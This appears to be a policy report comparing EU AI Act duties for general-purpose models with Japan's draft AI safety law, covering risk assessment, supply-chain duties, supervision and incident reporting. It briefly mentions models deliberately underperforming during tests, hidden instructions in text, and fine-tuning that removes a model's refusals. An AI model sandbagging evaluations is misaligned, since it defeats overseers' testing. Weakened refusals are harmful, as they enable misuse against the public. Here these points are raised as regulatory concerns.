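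A signatory first writes a framework that explains how it will assess and limit risk across all its models and who in the company is responsible. It must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that a model meets the condition for systemic risk. The framework also sets points during training and later use at which the company will run quick tests. For example, the company might test each time the compute used on a model doubles. It carries out the full assessment before the model goes on the market.

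A signatory to the Code first identifies the systemic risks. It must examine four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, including risks to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole. These can include bias and disinformation, but the signatory has more freedom to decide that they don't qualify. For each risk it identifies, the signatory writes scenarios, such as an intruder with ordinary skills using the model to shut down a hospital's records.

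The laboratory then analyses each risk. It gathers existing information, runs its own tests, models how the harm would come about, and estimates how likely and severe it would be. The tests can include sets of questions, simulated tasks, and experiments that compare what people can do with and without the model. Testers must try as hard as a realistic attacker would to bring out the model's abilities, and must consider whether the model might deliberately underperform during tests. These requirements address much of the problem that Greenblatt et al. demonstrated with their password-locked models.

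Signatories must also have outside evaluators test the model. A signatory can skip this if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the signatory has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is realistic, because few organisations can test models for biological weapons risks, but a signatory could also use it after starting its search late.

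The laboratory next compares the results with acceptance criteria that it wrote in advance. For each of the four specified risks, the criteria must include measurable tiers, usually defined by what the model can do, and the laboratory must leave a safety margin for error. Suppose the laboratory has decided that it will not release a model that breaks into a test network in 20% or more of its attempts. In 100 attempts, the model succeeds 14 times. The approximate 95% range for its true success rate is

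p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where *p* is the measured rate and *n* the number of attempts. With *p* = 0.14 and *n* = 100, the range runs from about 7% to 21%, so the laboratory can't be confident that the model is below its limit. If it ran 400 attempts and the model succeeded 56 times, the range would narrow to about 11% to 17%. The margin would then be real, at least for that network and those tools.

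If the risk is too high, the signatory adds safeguards and repeats the analysis. It could remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter inputs and outputs, or give access only to vetted customers. The signatory promises to go ahead with development, release or use only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it must restrict, delay or withdraw the model.

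Alongside this process, a signatory takes security measures and sets a goal that names the kinds of attackers it intends to keep out, including outside criminals and dishonest employees. A model is exempt from these measures if a more capable one is already free to download, since a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

The laboratory sends the AI Office a model report, normally by the time the model goes on the market. The report describes the model, the tests and the safeguards, explains why the remaining risk is acceptable, and states what would make that conclusion wrong. If the full report is late, the laboratory can send an interim one first and the complete one within 15 business days. The laboratory must update the report if it has reason to think the conclusion no longer holds, and at least every six months for its most capable models.

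The AI Office therefore does not approve models before release. It may receive the report on release day, after the company has made its decision, and would have to use its enforcement powers if it disagreed. The company also chooses its own acceptance criteria. One company might set its limit for network intrusions at 20% and another at 40%, and both could be following the Code's procedure. This discretion is the strongest evidence for Carey's complaint that the EU left companies to decide what systemic risk means.

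However, a company that writes down its limit before testing finds it harder to move the limit afterwards. The AI Office can also compare reports from several laboratories and ask the one with the loosest criteria to justify them. In 2024, methods for measuring these capabilities were still too crude to provide a sound basis for writing common limits into law. The procedure is a reasonable start if the AI Office has the staff to read the reports critically and is willing to challenge a company that sets its limits too high.

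### Signatories and companies that refused

The first list of signatories, from August 2025, contained more than two dozen companies that had accepted the whole Code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral AI. Most of the others were small companies with no model near 10^25 FLOP, so the safety chapter had no practical effect on them.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter and objected to the rest of the Code, particularly the copyright chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No large Chinese developer was on the list of signatories.

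The list is easy to confuse with the much longer list of signatories to a code of practice on AI-generated content. The European Commission announced more than 180 of those signatories when enforcement began in August 2026. That code covers labelling deepfakes and marking AI output so that software can detect it. It does not commit signatories to anything about the safety of a model.

A company that refuses the Code still has all the duties in the Act. Under Articles 53 and 55, it must show that it complies by "alternative adequate means", which the Commission then assesses. xAI must do this for documentation and copyright, and Meta for every duty that applies to its models. The Commission's guidelines suggest that such a company compare its own measures with the Code and explain the differences. They also warn it to expect more requests for information, because the AI Office will know less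 about how the company works.

The Code is thus legally voluntary, but it is also the standard for judging companies that reject it. If Meta used a different test for hacking ability, it would have to show that the test was adequate, whereas a signatory could point to the Code's procedure. Signing doesn't guarantee compliance with the Act, though, since the AI Office can still find that a signatory carried out the procedure badly.

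The safety chapter was also fairly easy for the leading laboratories to accept, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already published frameworks with capability thresholds and planned safeguards. The main change was that they would have to show an authority how they had applied these frameworks. xAI's choice fits this explanation, since the company accepted the safety chapter, which covers catastrophic risk, and rejected the one that could restrict its supply of training data.

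### Japan's proposed safety duty

The Japanese working group's outline of 18 November 2026 lists five matters for the new law, as 日本時事新聞 reports:

- a duty to take measures to secure safety against risks from AI
- a duty to report grave harm, and to answer government requests for reports
- government powers to recommend safety measures and to order them
- penalties for failing to report or disobeying an order
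- a larger role for AISI, which already evaluates the safety of models

The officials' draft from a week earlier had the same core, but it did not separate reports of grave harm from reports that the government requests, and it did not include AISI in its list of legal provisions.

The outline states the safety duty in a single line, with no mention of tests, outside evaluators, acceptance criteria or a report before release. This is less specific than the seven duties that Tonomura and colleagues proposed in 2024. A laboratory could reasonably conclude that it should measure its model's hacking ability, train it to refuse dangerous requests and watch for suspicious accounts. It should probably also protect the weights, because a thief could remove the refusals. But it would have to work this out for itself unless the bill or later guidance filled in the details.

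Officials could supply some of the content through recommendations. If they found that a laboratory had no way to detect customers planning attacks, they could recommend that it monitor accounts, and order it to do so if it refused. This way, the requirements can change with the technology. But the laboratory may learn what the law requires only after officials have decided that it fell short, which works against the outline's aim of making duties predictable. AISI could reduce this problem by publishing the tests and safeguards it expects.

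It is also unclear when the duty would begin. A laboratory can monitor accounts after release, but it has to train the model to refuse dangerous requests beforehand, so even a duty that took effect on the first day of service would require some earlier work. Such a duty would not necessarily let officials see the results before release, whereas the EU's Code often does for signatories that report early.

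The drafts contain no general duty to document a model, inform downstream companies, adopt a copyright policy or publish a summary of training data. This fits the decision to regulate only a few grave risks, since most of these duties serve other purposes. But documentation also matters for the specified risks. After an attack on a hospital, Japanese officials could demand the results of the laboratory's hacking tests, but the laboratory might never have run any. A short provision requiring providers to test for the specified risks and keep the results would solve this without adopting all of Article 53.

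News reports of the government's outline of 27 November are no more specific. IT之家, relaying Kyodo, reports that companies that develop and operate high-performance AI would have to take safety measures and report serious accidents. Read literally, "develop" could cover more companies than the working group's term "AI service providers", but it may just be the news agency's shorthand.

### The hearing of 11 November

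The working group asked the six companies it invited on 11 November how they viewed the risks of AI (including advanced ones such as cyberattacks and CBRNE terrorism), what they were doing about safety, and what combination of hard and soft law they thought Japan needed. According to 日本時事新聞, the companies gave their views before the members discussed where to set the performance level, whom to regulate, and what duties and powers to create.

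Positions are known in any detail only for Anthropic Japan, Google and SB Intuitions, a Japanese subsidiary of SoftBank that develops language models. The newspaper could not extract the text of NTT's paper, and the other two papers remain confidential.

Anthropic asked for the most regulation. The binding duties it proposed included reporting serious incidents and producing a risk report every six months, which is close to the updates that signatories of the EU's Code already promise. Google wanted any reporting duty to follow existing rules on cyber incidents and to cover mainly cases that had caused serious damage in Japan. SB Intuitions was most concerned about trade secrets and the burden of supplying information.

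The table compares their main requests with the outline that the working group produced a week later, using the account in 日本時事新聞.

| Company | Request | Outline of 18 November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Japan | Binding duty to report serious incidents | Included |
| Anthropic Japan | Binding risk reports every six months | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic Japan | One evaluation and one report valid in every country | Aims for consistency with foreign rules, but does not promise to accept foreign reports |
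| Google | No duties before release | Not settled |
| Google | Incident reports mainly for serious damage that has occurred in Japan | Government could also seek information when grave harm is only likely |
| Google | Safety standards for all providers, whatever their size or origin | Foreign providers included, but only for capable AI with a certain level of use in Japan |
| SB Intuitions | Reports limited to what is necessary, with protection for trade secrets | Would consider ways to protect sensitive information |
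| SB Intuitions | The same rules for services supplied from abroad | Included |

The outline overlaps with much of what the companies wanted, but this is weak evidence that the companies persuaded the working group. Members had already raised foreign enforcement and legal certainty on 28 October. Officials also brought their draft safety duty to the hearing, so they had written it before the companies spoke. The promises to protect trade secrets and avoid duplicate procedures are more likely to reflect the companies' influence.

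The working group sided against Google on the most important disagreement, which was whether the government could ask questions only after serious damage had occurred in Japan. That limit would leave the government with little more power than it has under Article 16 of the current law. Google's concern about excessive reporting is fair, but a clear definition of likely harm would address it while weakening safety less.

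Anthropic's half-yearly reports would have helped with the same problem. Officials who receive regular reports can spot a worrying trend without already knowing what to ask. The outline relies instead on companies to report harm and on officials to ask good questions at the right time. A small government team that has only just begun to supervise frontier models could find it difficult to know what to ask and when.

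### Japan's voluntary principles on training data

Japan is dealing with training data separately and without penalties, partly because its copyright law is more permissive than the EU's. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of the Copyright Act has let developers use protected works without permission for data analysis, including AI training, unless this would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests. The law gives owners no general right to opt out, so a duty to look for opt-outs, like the one in Article 53 of the EU AI Act, would have much less effect in Japan.

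Publishers, artists and musicians still want to know what training data developers have used. Japan's draft principles on intellectual property and transparency in generative AI address this concern. According to *Japan urges AI firms to disclose training data to combat IP infringement*, a 2026 Kyodo report in Japan Today, an expert panel had largely approved the draft and the government planned to finalise it soon. The principles would apply to domestic companies and to foreign companies that offer services for Japan.

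Companies would publish an overview of the programs they use to collect data from the web, and avoid collecting from pirate sites. They would also answer certain questions from individuals. For example, a manga artist preparing a lawsuit over an AI-generated image that resembles her work could, under certain conditions, ask the developer whether its training data included her manga. The person who made the image could ask a similar question. The developer would not have to reveal trade secrets or information that could endanger security.

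The voluntary Japanese principles go further than the binding EU summary in one respect. Under them, the artist could get an answer about her own work, whereas from the EU summary she would learn only which websites the developer had used most. But she could not force the developer to answer, and a developer that expects to lose a lawsuit has a reason to call the information a trade secret.

The principles use the "comply or explain" method found in corporate governance codes. A company either follows each principle or explains why it does not. This can work well if investors or customers read the explanations and punish companies for poor ones. It is less likely to work for a manga artist, who owns no shares in the developer and may never have been its customer.

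Business groups also found the draft unclear. In comments dated 26 January 2026 on an earlier version, the Japan Association of New Economy, a federation of mainly internet companies, asked which article of the AI Promotion Act the principles were based on and what would count as a satisfactory explanation. It also asked the government to collect good examples of companies complying and explaining. It proposed that listed companies make their disclosures in the governance and securities reports they already publish. This would save the companies work, but artists seeking information about training data are unlikely to look in those reports first.

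The legal basis for the principles is open to question. Kyodo describes them as based on the AI Promotion Act, and the draft that the federation saw was written with the Act's purpose in mind, but neither link to the Act gives officials the power to demand answers. At most, officials could use the Act's general provisions to ask for cooperation, as they did in the inquiry that some companies ignored.

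Japan also has a broader voluntary guideline under Article 13 of the Act. In its draft outline, the Cabinet Office asked research institutions and businesses to make their AI sufficiently safe, be transparent enough to build trust, and consider the people whose data make innovation possible. It presented the guideline as part of a flexible response to risk, in which AISI would carry out technical evaluations of models. An honest developer that followed this guideline and the AI Guidelines for Business could do much of what Articles 53 and 55 of the EU AI Act require, but it could choose how much detail to provide and stop at any time.

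### The duties side by side

In the table, "law" means a duty already in force, "proposal" means a duty in the Japanese drafts of November 2026, and "voluntary" means a promise or recommendation that a company may decline. EU duties apply to all general-purpose models unless otherwise noted.

| Duty | EU | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Write technical documentation for the authorities | Law, with an exemption for some open-source models | No general duty proposed; answering government requests is a proposal |
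| Inform downstream providers | Law, with the same exemption | Voluntary |
| Have a copyright policy | Law | No general duty; avoiding pirate sites is voluntary |
| Publish information about training data | Law: summary of content | Voluntary: overview of data-collection programs |
| Tell copyright owners whether their works were used | No duty to answer for each work | Voluntary, on request and under conditions |
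| Evaluate the model and test it adversarially | Law, for systemic-risk models | Not specified; could form part of the proposed safety duty |
| Assess and reduce serious risks | Law, for systemic-risk models; covers systemic risks in general | Proposal, for high-performance AI; covers specified risks only |
| Set acceptance criteria and hold back a model that fails them | Voluntary, under the Code | Not specified |
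| Send the authorities a safety report around release | Voluntary, under the Code | Not specified |
| Protect the model against theft and intrusion | Law, for systemic-risk models | Not specified; could form part of the proposed safety duty |
| Report serious incidents | Law, for systemic-risk models | Proposal, for high-performance AI |

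## Dividing responsibility between model makers and application makers

In the EU, the laboratory has duties for its model and the software company has separate duties for its tool. A company that sells a high-risk tool must show that the whole tool meets the AI Act's requirements, including the model that another company trained. Japan's drafts would put a new safety duty on the laboratory and leave the tool to whatever law already governs its use.

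### Building a high-risk system on someone else's model

Once the high-risk rules apply, the provider of a recruitment tool must manage its risks, use suitable data and write technical documentation. The tool must keep logs, allow a person to oversee it, and be accurate and resistant to attack. The provider checks the tool against these requirements before selling it and signs a declaration that it complies. The employer has lighter duties, such as following the instructions and putting competent people in charge of the tool.

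The software company can do much of this alone. To check for bias, it can run 2,000 old CVs through the tool and compare the scores of men and women with similar qualifications. Resistance to attack is harder to test, because it depends partly on how the laboratory trained the model to treat instructions hidden in text. The company might try a few hundred hidden instructions, while the laboratory may have tried a million and know which ones still work.

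The documentation that Article 53 requires from the laboratory need not list such weaknesses. Article 25 of the Act could fill this gap, because it requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The original wording covered suppliers of AI systems, tools, services, components and processes. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the legal text of the AI Omnibus, added "AI model" to the list and made breaches punishable by fines. The exemption for people who publish free open-source tools does not extend to publishers of open-source general-purpose models.

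Article 25 leaves the details to the two companies. A laboratory with many thousands of business customers will probably offer standard terms, and a company with forty staff will have little chance of changing them. The AI Office may recommend template contract terms, which could help if laboratories accept them. The European Commission has also opened a channel for downstream providers to report model providers they think have broken the rules, but a company whose only product depends on one laboratory may hesitate to report it.

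### Taking over a provider's duties

A company can become the provider of a high-risk system that it did not build. Under Article 25, this happens if the company:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk
- changes the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

If the supermarket chain offered the recruitment tool to its franchisees under its own brand, it would become the provider, although a contract could leave the provider's duties with the software company. A modification is substantial if the original provider did not plan for it when assessing the tool, and it either affects the tool's compliance or changes its purpose. Connecting the tool to applicants' social media profiles would probably be a substantial modification, but giving more weight to forklift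 licences through a setting that the software company had already tested would not.

Of the ways to become a provider, changing a system's purpose may be the easiest to do by accident. Suppose a supermarket's personnel manager pastes forty CVs into a general chatbot and asks it to choose ten people to interview. The laboratory sold the chatbot as an all-purpose assistant, so the supermarket has arguably turned it into a recruitment system and become its provider. The supermarket would then have to assess and document a product it knows almost nothing about, which few employers are likely to realise.

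The original provider is no longer responsible for that system, but it has to help the new provider. Under the Omnibus, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. This is more than Article 53 guarantees to a company that buys a model.

However, the original provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of service might be enough, and a laboratory has good reason to include one. The supermarket would then have all of a provider's duties but no right to the laboratory's help. This is fair to a laboratory whose customer ignored a clear warning, but it does little to protect the applicants whose CVs the chatbot ranked.

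### When fine-tuning creates a new model provider

A software company that further trains another company's model changes the model as well as its own tool. If every such company became a model provider, thousands of small firms would need copyright policies and summaries of training data. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 therefore count a company as the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

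If the company trains all the model's parameters, the rule of thumb for training compute gives

6 × N × D₂ > (6 × N × D₁) / 3, and therefore D₂ > D₁ / 3

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D₁* the number of tokens in the original training and *D₂* the number in the further training. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP and 15 trillion tokens, so the mark is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or 5 trillion more tokens. A recruitment company with two million past applications of 500 tokens each has only 1 billion tokens. Training on them takes 4.2 × 10^20 FLOP, one five-thousandth of the mark. The company remains the provider of its tool and does not become the provider of a model.

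If a company cannot find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP if that model carries systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP if it does not. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the threshold would fall to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 79 billion tokens of training. A company that trained the model on 100 billion tokens of medical text would therefore become a model provider if the laboratory had kept its compute figures secret, but would be far below the threshold if the laboratory had published them. One company's duties would then depend on another's openness, which is odd, though few companies train on this scale.

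A company whose changes exceed the threshold has to document only those changes, such as the new training data. If the original model was classified as posing systemic risk, the company also takes on the systemic-risk duties for the modified version.

The one-third threshold spares small firms and is easy to calculate, but compute is an even worse guide to danger for modified models than for new ones. Training the 70-billion-parameter model on 5 million tokens of harmful answers could remove its refusals, yet would take only 2.1 × 10^18 FLOP, a millionth of the threshold. The Commission could still argue that the change significantly increased systemic risk, because the threshold is only indicative. But a company that checked only the threshold would conclude that it had no duties as a model provider. The guidelines would be better if they also covered anyone who deliberately weakens a model's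 safeguards before supplying it to others, however little compute that takes.

### Who supervises each layer

The AI Office supervises all general-purpose models, while national authorities supervise most of the systems that other companies build on them. Article 75, as amended by the Omnibus, gives the AI Office sole responsibility for a system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and its model. One reason the European Union gives is coherence, since the AI Office already supervises the model.

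Exceptions apply to areas with specialised regulators. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, lists regulated products, the administration of justice, and systems used by police, border authorities and financial institutions. The Omnibus also excludes critical infrastructure such as electricity supply. The table shows who would supervise the system in five cases.

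| Case | Supervisor of the system |
|---|---|
| A software company builds a recruitment tool on the laboratory's model | National authority |
| The laboratory builds its own recruitment tool | AI Office |
| The laboratory's subsidiary builds the tool | AI Office |
| The laboratory builds diagnostic software that is a medical device | National authority |
| A designated very large online platform includes a chatbot built on another company's model | AI Office |

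The AI Office's responsibility covers the organisation using the system only if that organisation is the provider or belongs to the provider's group. If a supermarket used the laboratory's own recruitment tool, a complaint about biased rankings could therefore involve two authorities. The AI Office would check whether the laboratory had tested the tool, and the national authority would check whether the supermarket had kept a competent person in charge. A national authority that suspects the laboratory can ask the AI Office to investigate, which has four months to announce whether it will.

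When a different company built the tool, the national authority may need information that only the laboratory has. If the authority cannot obtain it, it can ask the AI Office to compel the laboratory, and the AI Office must pass on what it considers relevant within 30 days. This is a sensible link between the two layers, but it needs a working national authority. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had notified the Commission of their single contact point for supervision, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a Chinese news report citing the European Parliament's research service.

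### The AI Omnibus and the order of the rules

The original Act would have applied the high-risk rules for hiring and similar uses from 2 August 2026, the day enforcement of the model rules began. The Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed the high-risk rules.

| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
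| High-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Legislators gave two main reasons for the delay: the technical standards for compliance and the national authorities were both behind schedule. According to The Decoder's *Europe's answer to AI regulation complexity*, IT lawyer Joerg Heidrich considered a postponement inevitable because companies could hardly have met the original date.

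The delay is easy to defend for accuracy and resistance to attack, because without a standard a company has to guess how much is enough. It is harder to defend for the employer's duty to put a competent person in charge, which needs no technical standard. Legislators could have kept the original timetable for a few such duties, but they postponed these too.

As a result, laboratories must already give downstream companies information to help them meet duties that most of those companies do not yet have. A careful company can still use the information to design its tool around the model's limits and prepare for 2027. But Article 25 has been postponed. Until it applies, the software company has no legal right to a written agreement with the laboratory, and an employer that repurposes a chatbot does not become its provider.

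Until December 2027, the AI Act does not require anyone to test a recruitment tool for bias, keep its logs or have a person oversee it. The Act's bans and some duties to inform people already apply, as do discrimination and data protection law. But a rejected applicant has to suspect discrimination before she can complain, and she will find it hard to prove discrimination without logs. The model maker's systemic-risk duties are a poor substitute because its tests do not cover the finished tool. For now, the EU relies on general law to deal with biased hiring tools, much as Japan intends to do permanently.

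The gap will last longer for some products. A high-risk system already on the market when its rules start to apply has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. The European Union explains in recital 39 that one lawfully sold unit is enough to protect later units of the same type and model. A company planning to launch a recruitment tool in January 2028 therefore has a reason to sell one copy in November 2027. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

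Tools built on bought-in models may lose this protection fairly quickly. Laboratories often withdraw old models within a few years, and replacing the model looks like a significant change to the tool's design, though the regulation does not settle whether it is one. If regulators treated a new model as routine maintenance, a recruitment tool could change models several times without ever having to comply.

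### Japan's upstream-first approach

On 11 November, the Japanese working group's officials began by distinguishing those who supply AI as a service from those who use it. They proposed considering binding duties for suppliers and relying on existing statutes and guidelines for users. But the recruitment software company also supplies AI as a service, so under this distinction alone it could have had the same duties as the laboratory.

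According to 日本時事新聞, the outline of 18 November considers it reasonable for the upstream AI service provider to take the safety measures. The outline urges caution about giving the same duties to companies that only build in an AI whose safety the law already secures, because of the effect on innovation.

This approach suits the specified risks because the laboratory is best placed to reduce them. If 3,000 companies that use the model had to repeat the laboratory's work, it would cost a great deal and add little safety. The approach also adds no duties for small firms, which matters to a government that wants more Japanese companies to use AI.

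The principle is less clear for companies that do more than build a model into a product. Suppose a security firm connects a model to network scanners, trains it on past intrusions and lets it work unattended for hours. The result may be much better at breaking into networks than the model the laboratory tested. The outline has no equivalent of the EU's one-third compute threshold for deciding when such a firm should take on duties of its own. A capability test would suit the outline's "core role" standard better than a compute threshold.

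The reasoning also assumes that someone upstream already has the duty. If the original developer falls outside the law, nobody has secured the model's safety, and a company that offers it as a service in Japan has a weak claim to an exemption. The outline recommends only caution, so the government could still impose a lighter duty on downstream companies, such as reporting grave harm.

Unlike Articles 25 and 53 of the EU Act, the drafts do not mention a duty to pass information down the supply chain, so a Japanese software company would have to rely on its contract and on the AI Guidelines for Business. According to 日本時事新聞, the planned update of those guidelines would sort measures for AI agents and robots by developer, provider and user. This would give the company a list of things to ask for, but the laboratory could refuse.

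Japan has also not settled who pays when an application fails. A government panel on AI and digital reform discussed this on 24 November, using a hypothetical case that 日本時事新聞 describes. A customer tells a shopping assistant to buy one pair of earphones for no more than 20,000 yen, and it orders a pair costing 50,000 yen. One company developed the ordering function, another supplied the assistant, and a shop accepted the order.

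The panel's officials said the developer could be responsible for designing the function properly, the supplier for explaining the service and designing it well, and the customer for managing the permissions she gives. They listed no responsibilities for the shop and did not decide who should pay for the earphones. The officials want to avoid a "responsibility gap" in which nobody is liable, and the panel will continue this work in 2027. Japan may therefore have a law on preventing AI-assisted terrorism before it has clear rules on who is liable for an unwanted purchase.

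### A hospital triage tool under both regimes

A medical software company wants to sell a triage tool that helps emergency departments decide whom to treat first. A nurse enters the patient's symptoms, pulse and blood pressure, and the tool suggests one of five urgency levels. The company builds the tool on an AI laboratory's general-purpose model, which has 400 billion parameters and was trained with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. It fine-tunes the model on a million past cases of 500 tokens each, using 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP.

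In the EU, the threshold is a third of the original compute, or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and the fine-tuning uses one ten-thousandth of that. The laboratory therefore remains the only model provider. Because its model is above 10^25 FLOP, it has the systemic-risk duties as well as the basic ones, unless it has persuaded the Commission to exclude the model from the upper class.

The software company is the provider of a high-risk system because Annex III lists emergency patient triage. The tool is probably also a medical device, since it informs decisions about individual patients, so EU medical-device law already applies and will usually require an independent body to assess the tool before sale. The delay is therefore less serious for the hospital than for the job applicant, who has no comparable product law to protect her.

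Under the Omnibus, a tool that is in both groups follows the medical-device procedure, with the AI Act's requirements added. But it does not specify whether those requirements apply from December 2027, the date for listed uses, or August 2028, the date for regulated products, so a cautious company would prepare for the earlier date. By August 2027, the Commission must also identify where product laws already give equivalent protection, so some of the AI Act's requirements for medical devices may be reduced before they apply.

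The hospital, as the deployer, will have to follow the tool's instructions and have trained staff oversee it. A public hospital will also have to assess how the tool could affect patients' fundamental rights before first using it. A national authority will supervise both the tool and the hospital, while the AI Office supervises the model.

In Japan, the software company would probably need approval for the tool under the law on medicines and medical devices. Only doctors may practise medicine, and the health ministry has held since 2018 that a doctor who uses AI in diagnosis is responsible for the final decision. The officials' paper for the reform panel applies similar reasoning to licensed work in general. A qualified professional can usually use AI as an aid, as 日本時事新聞 reports, but a product that replaces licensed work for the general public may break the law. The company could sometimes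 count as doing the work itself, even though the customer operates the product. The same triage tool could therefore be lawful in a hospital but unlawful as a phone app that tells people whether they need a doctor.

If the bill follows the working group's outline and covers the model, the laboratory would have the safety duty. The software company would probably have no duties under the bill, because it sells a specialised service with a covered AI built in.

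The table compares four things that could go wrong, assuming that the EU's high-risk rules apply and Japan has enacted the drafts.

| Event | EU | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| The tool rates too many women with heart attacks as non-urgent | Software company must correct the tool under the AI Act and medical-device law | Medical-device law applies; not a specified risk |
| The hospital uses the tool to send patients home without any human check | Hospital probably becomes the provider | Medical practice law applies to the hospital and its doctors |
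| A criminal uses the same model to break into the hospital's network | Laboratory must have assessed and reduced the risk | Laboratory must have taken safety measures |
| The laboratory updates the model and the tool's ratings change | Software company is responsible for the tool; its agreement with the laboratory should cover updates | Contract and medical-device law apply, unless the result is grave disruption |

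The first fault probably comes from the past cases, in which staff may have missed heart attacks in women more often than in men. The laboratory never saw those records, so both regimes sensibly leave the correction to the software company. Unlike Japan, the EU will also require the company to examine its training data for such bias, regardless of what medical-device law requires.

The update is harder to deal with because neither company may notice the problem. The laboratory tests the new version for hacking ability and general performance, finds it better, and switches all its customers to it overnight. The tool then gives chest pain a lower priority. In the EU, the written agreement could require thirty days' notice and continued access to the old version, which would give the software company time to rerun its tests. In Japan, a careful software company could negotiate the same terms,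 but the laboratory would have no legal duty to agree to any. The laboratory's safety duty might apply if the tool failed in 300 hospitals at once, since that could count as unexpected behaviour causing grave disruption, but it almost certainly would not apply if only one hospital used the tool.

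## Supervision, incident reports and penalties

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents from model providers and test their models, and the European Commission has been able to fine them. Japanese officials can still only ask providers to cooperate. The bill outlined in November would let them give providers orders and punish those that disobey, but it would probably not let them punish a provider for carelessness alone.

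### The AI Office's powers in order of force

The AI Office has described "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first tool for checking compliance and clearing up questions, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). These talks will continue, and may intensify, now that the rules are enforceable. If they don't resolve a concern, the AI Office can use its formal legal powers.

Article 91 covers requests for documents and information. If the AI Office heard that criminals had used a laboratory's model to hack into hospital computer systems, it could ask for the laboratory's risk assessment, the results of its hacking tests and a description of how it monitors accounts. The Commission can fine a provider for ignoring such a request or giving an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer, even if the model turns out to be safe.

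Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the documents leave doubts about compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, for example after a qualified alert from the panel of independent scientists. It may appoint outside experts. It may also demand access to the model through the interface that customers use or by other technical means, including source code (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Access matters because a laboratory's own test results depend on how hard its testers tried.

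Article 93 lets the Commission require a provider to meet its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a serious and substantiated concern. This protects providers from orders based on newspaper reports, but it also means the Commission must wait for the AI Office, or experts it appoints, to test the model.

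A restriction might let the laboratory offer the model in the EU only to vetted customers, or only without a particular function. A withdrawal would stop further supply. A recall would also aim to end the use of copies that customers already have.

These measures hurt companies that have done nothing wrong. If the Commission withdrew the model behind the recruitment tool, the software company and every other company that had built on that model would have to find another and repeat their bias tests. In *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, an article for the German website KIberblick, Cornelißen (2026) advises firms to record a model's availability in the EU as a separate project risk, and to write their software so that they can switch models by changing a setting. That is sensible, but checking that the new model ranks applicants fairly takes much longer than changing a setting. The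 Commission therefore has good reason to keep withdrawal for extreme cases.

Before ordering anything, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments to address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this with EU competition law, where a company can avoid a formal finding that it broke the rules by offering remedies. A laboratory might promise to block accounts that show signs of planning intrusions and to send the AI Office monthly figures. Such a promise could take effect within weeks, while a disputed order could take years to get through the courts. If the promise is vague, however, making it binding doesn't clarify what the provider has to do.

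Article 101 sets the maximum fine. For a provider with worldwide annual turnover *T*, it is

maximum fine = the higher of 0.03 × T and €15 million

The two amounts are equal at a turnover of €500 million. To impose a fine, the Commission must find that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, and consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The provider can appeal to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The EU allows higher maximum fines under its data protection law (4% of turnover) and the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms (6%).

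Christoph sees an advantage in having the Commission impose these fines directly. Authorities in 27 national systems enforce the data protection law, and critics have accused some of them of inconsistency and understaffing. A model provider deals only with the Commission, so it cannot benefit from settling in the country with the weakest supervisor.

### Deadlines for reporting serious incidents

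Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but sets no deadline in days. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

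The Code of Practice sets the deadline for a signatory's first incident report to the AI Office according to the harm its model led to, or may have led to.

| Result | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
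| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

Until the incident is resolved, the signatory sends an update at least every four weeks, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The deadlines for different types of incident are probably ordered by how fast the damage can spread, since a death is worse than a power cut but has a longer deadline.

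The period begins when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, not when the harm occurs. Suppose criminals break into a hospital's network on 1 March, and on 20 March the company finds the accounts they used. With a five-day limit, the first report is due on 25 March, more than three weeks after the attack. A company that never checked its user accounts might never have to report, so the effectiveness of the deadlines depends on how well companies monitor for misuse.

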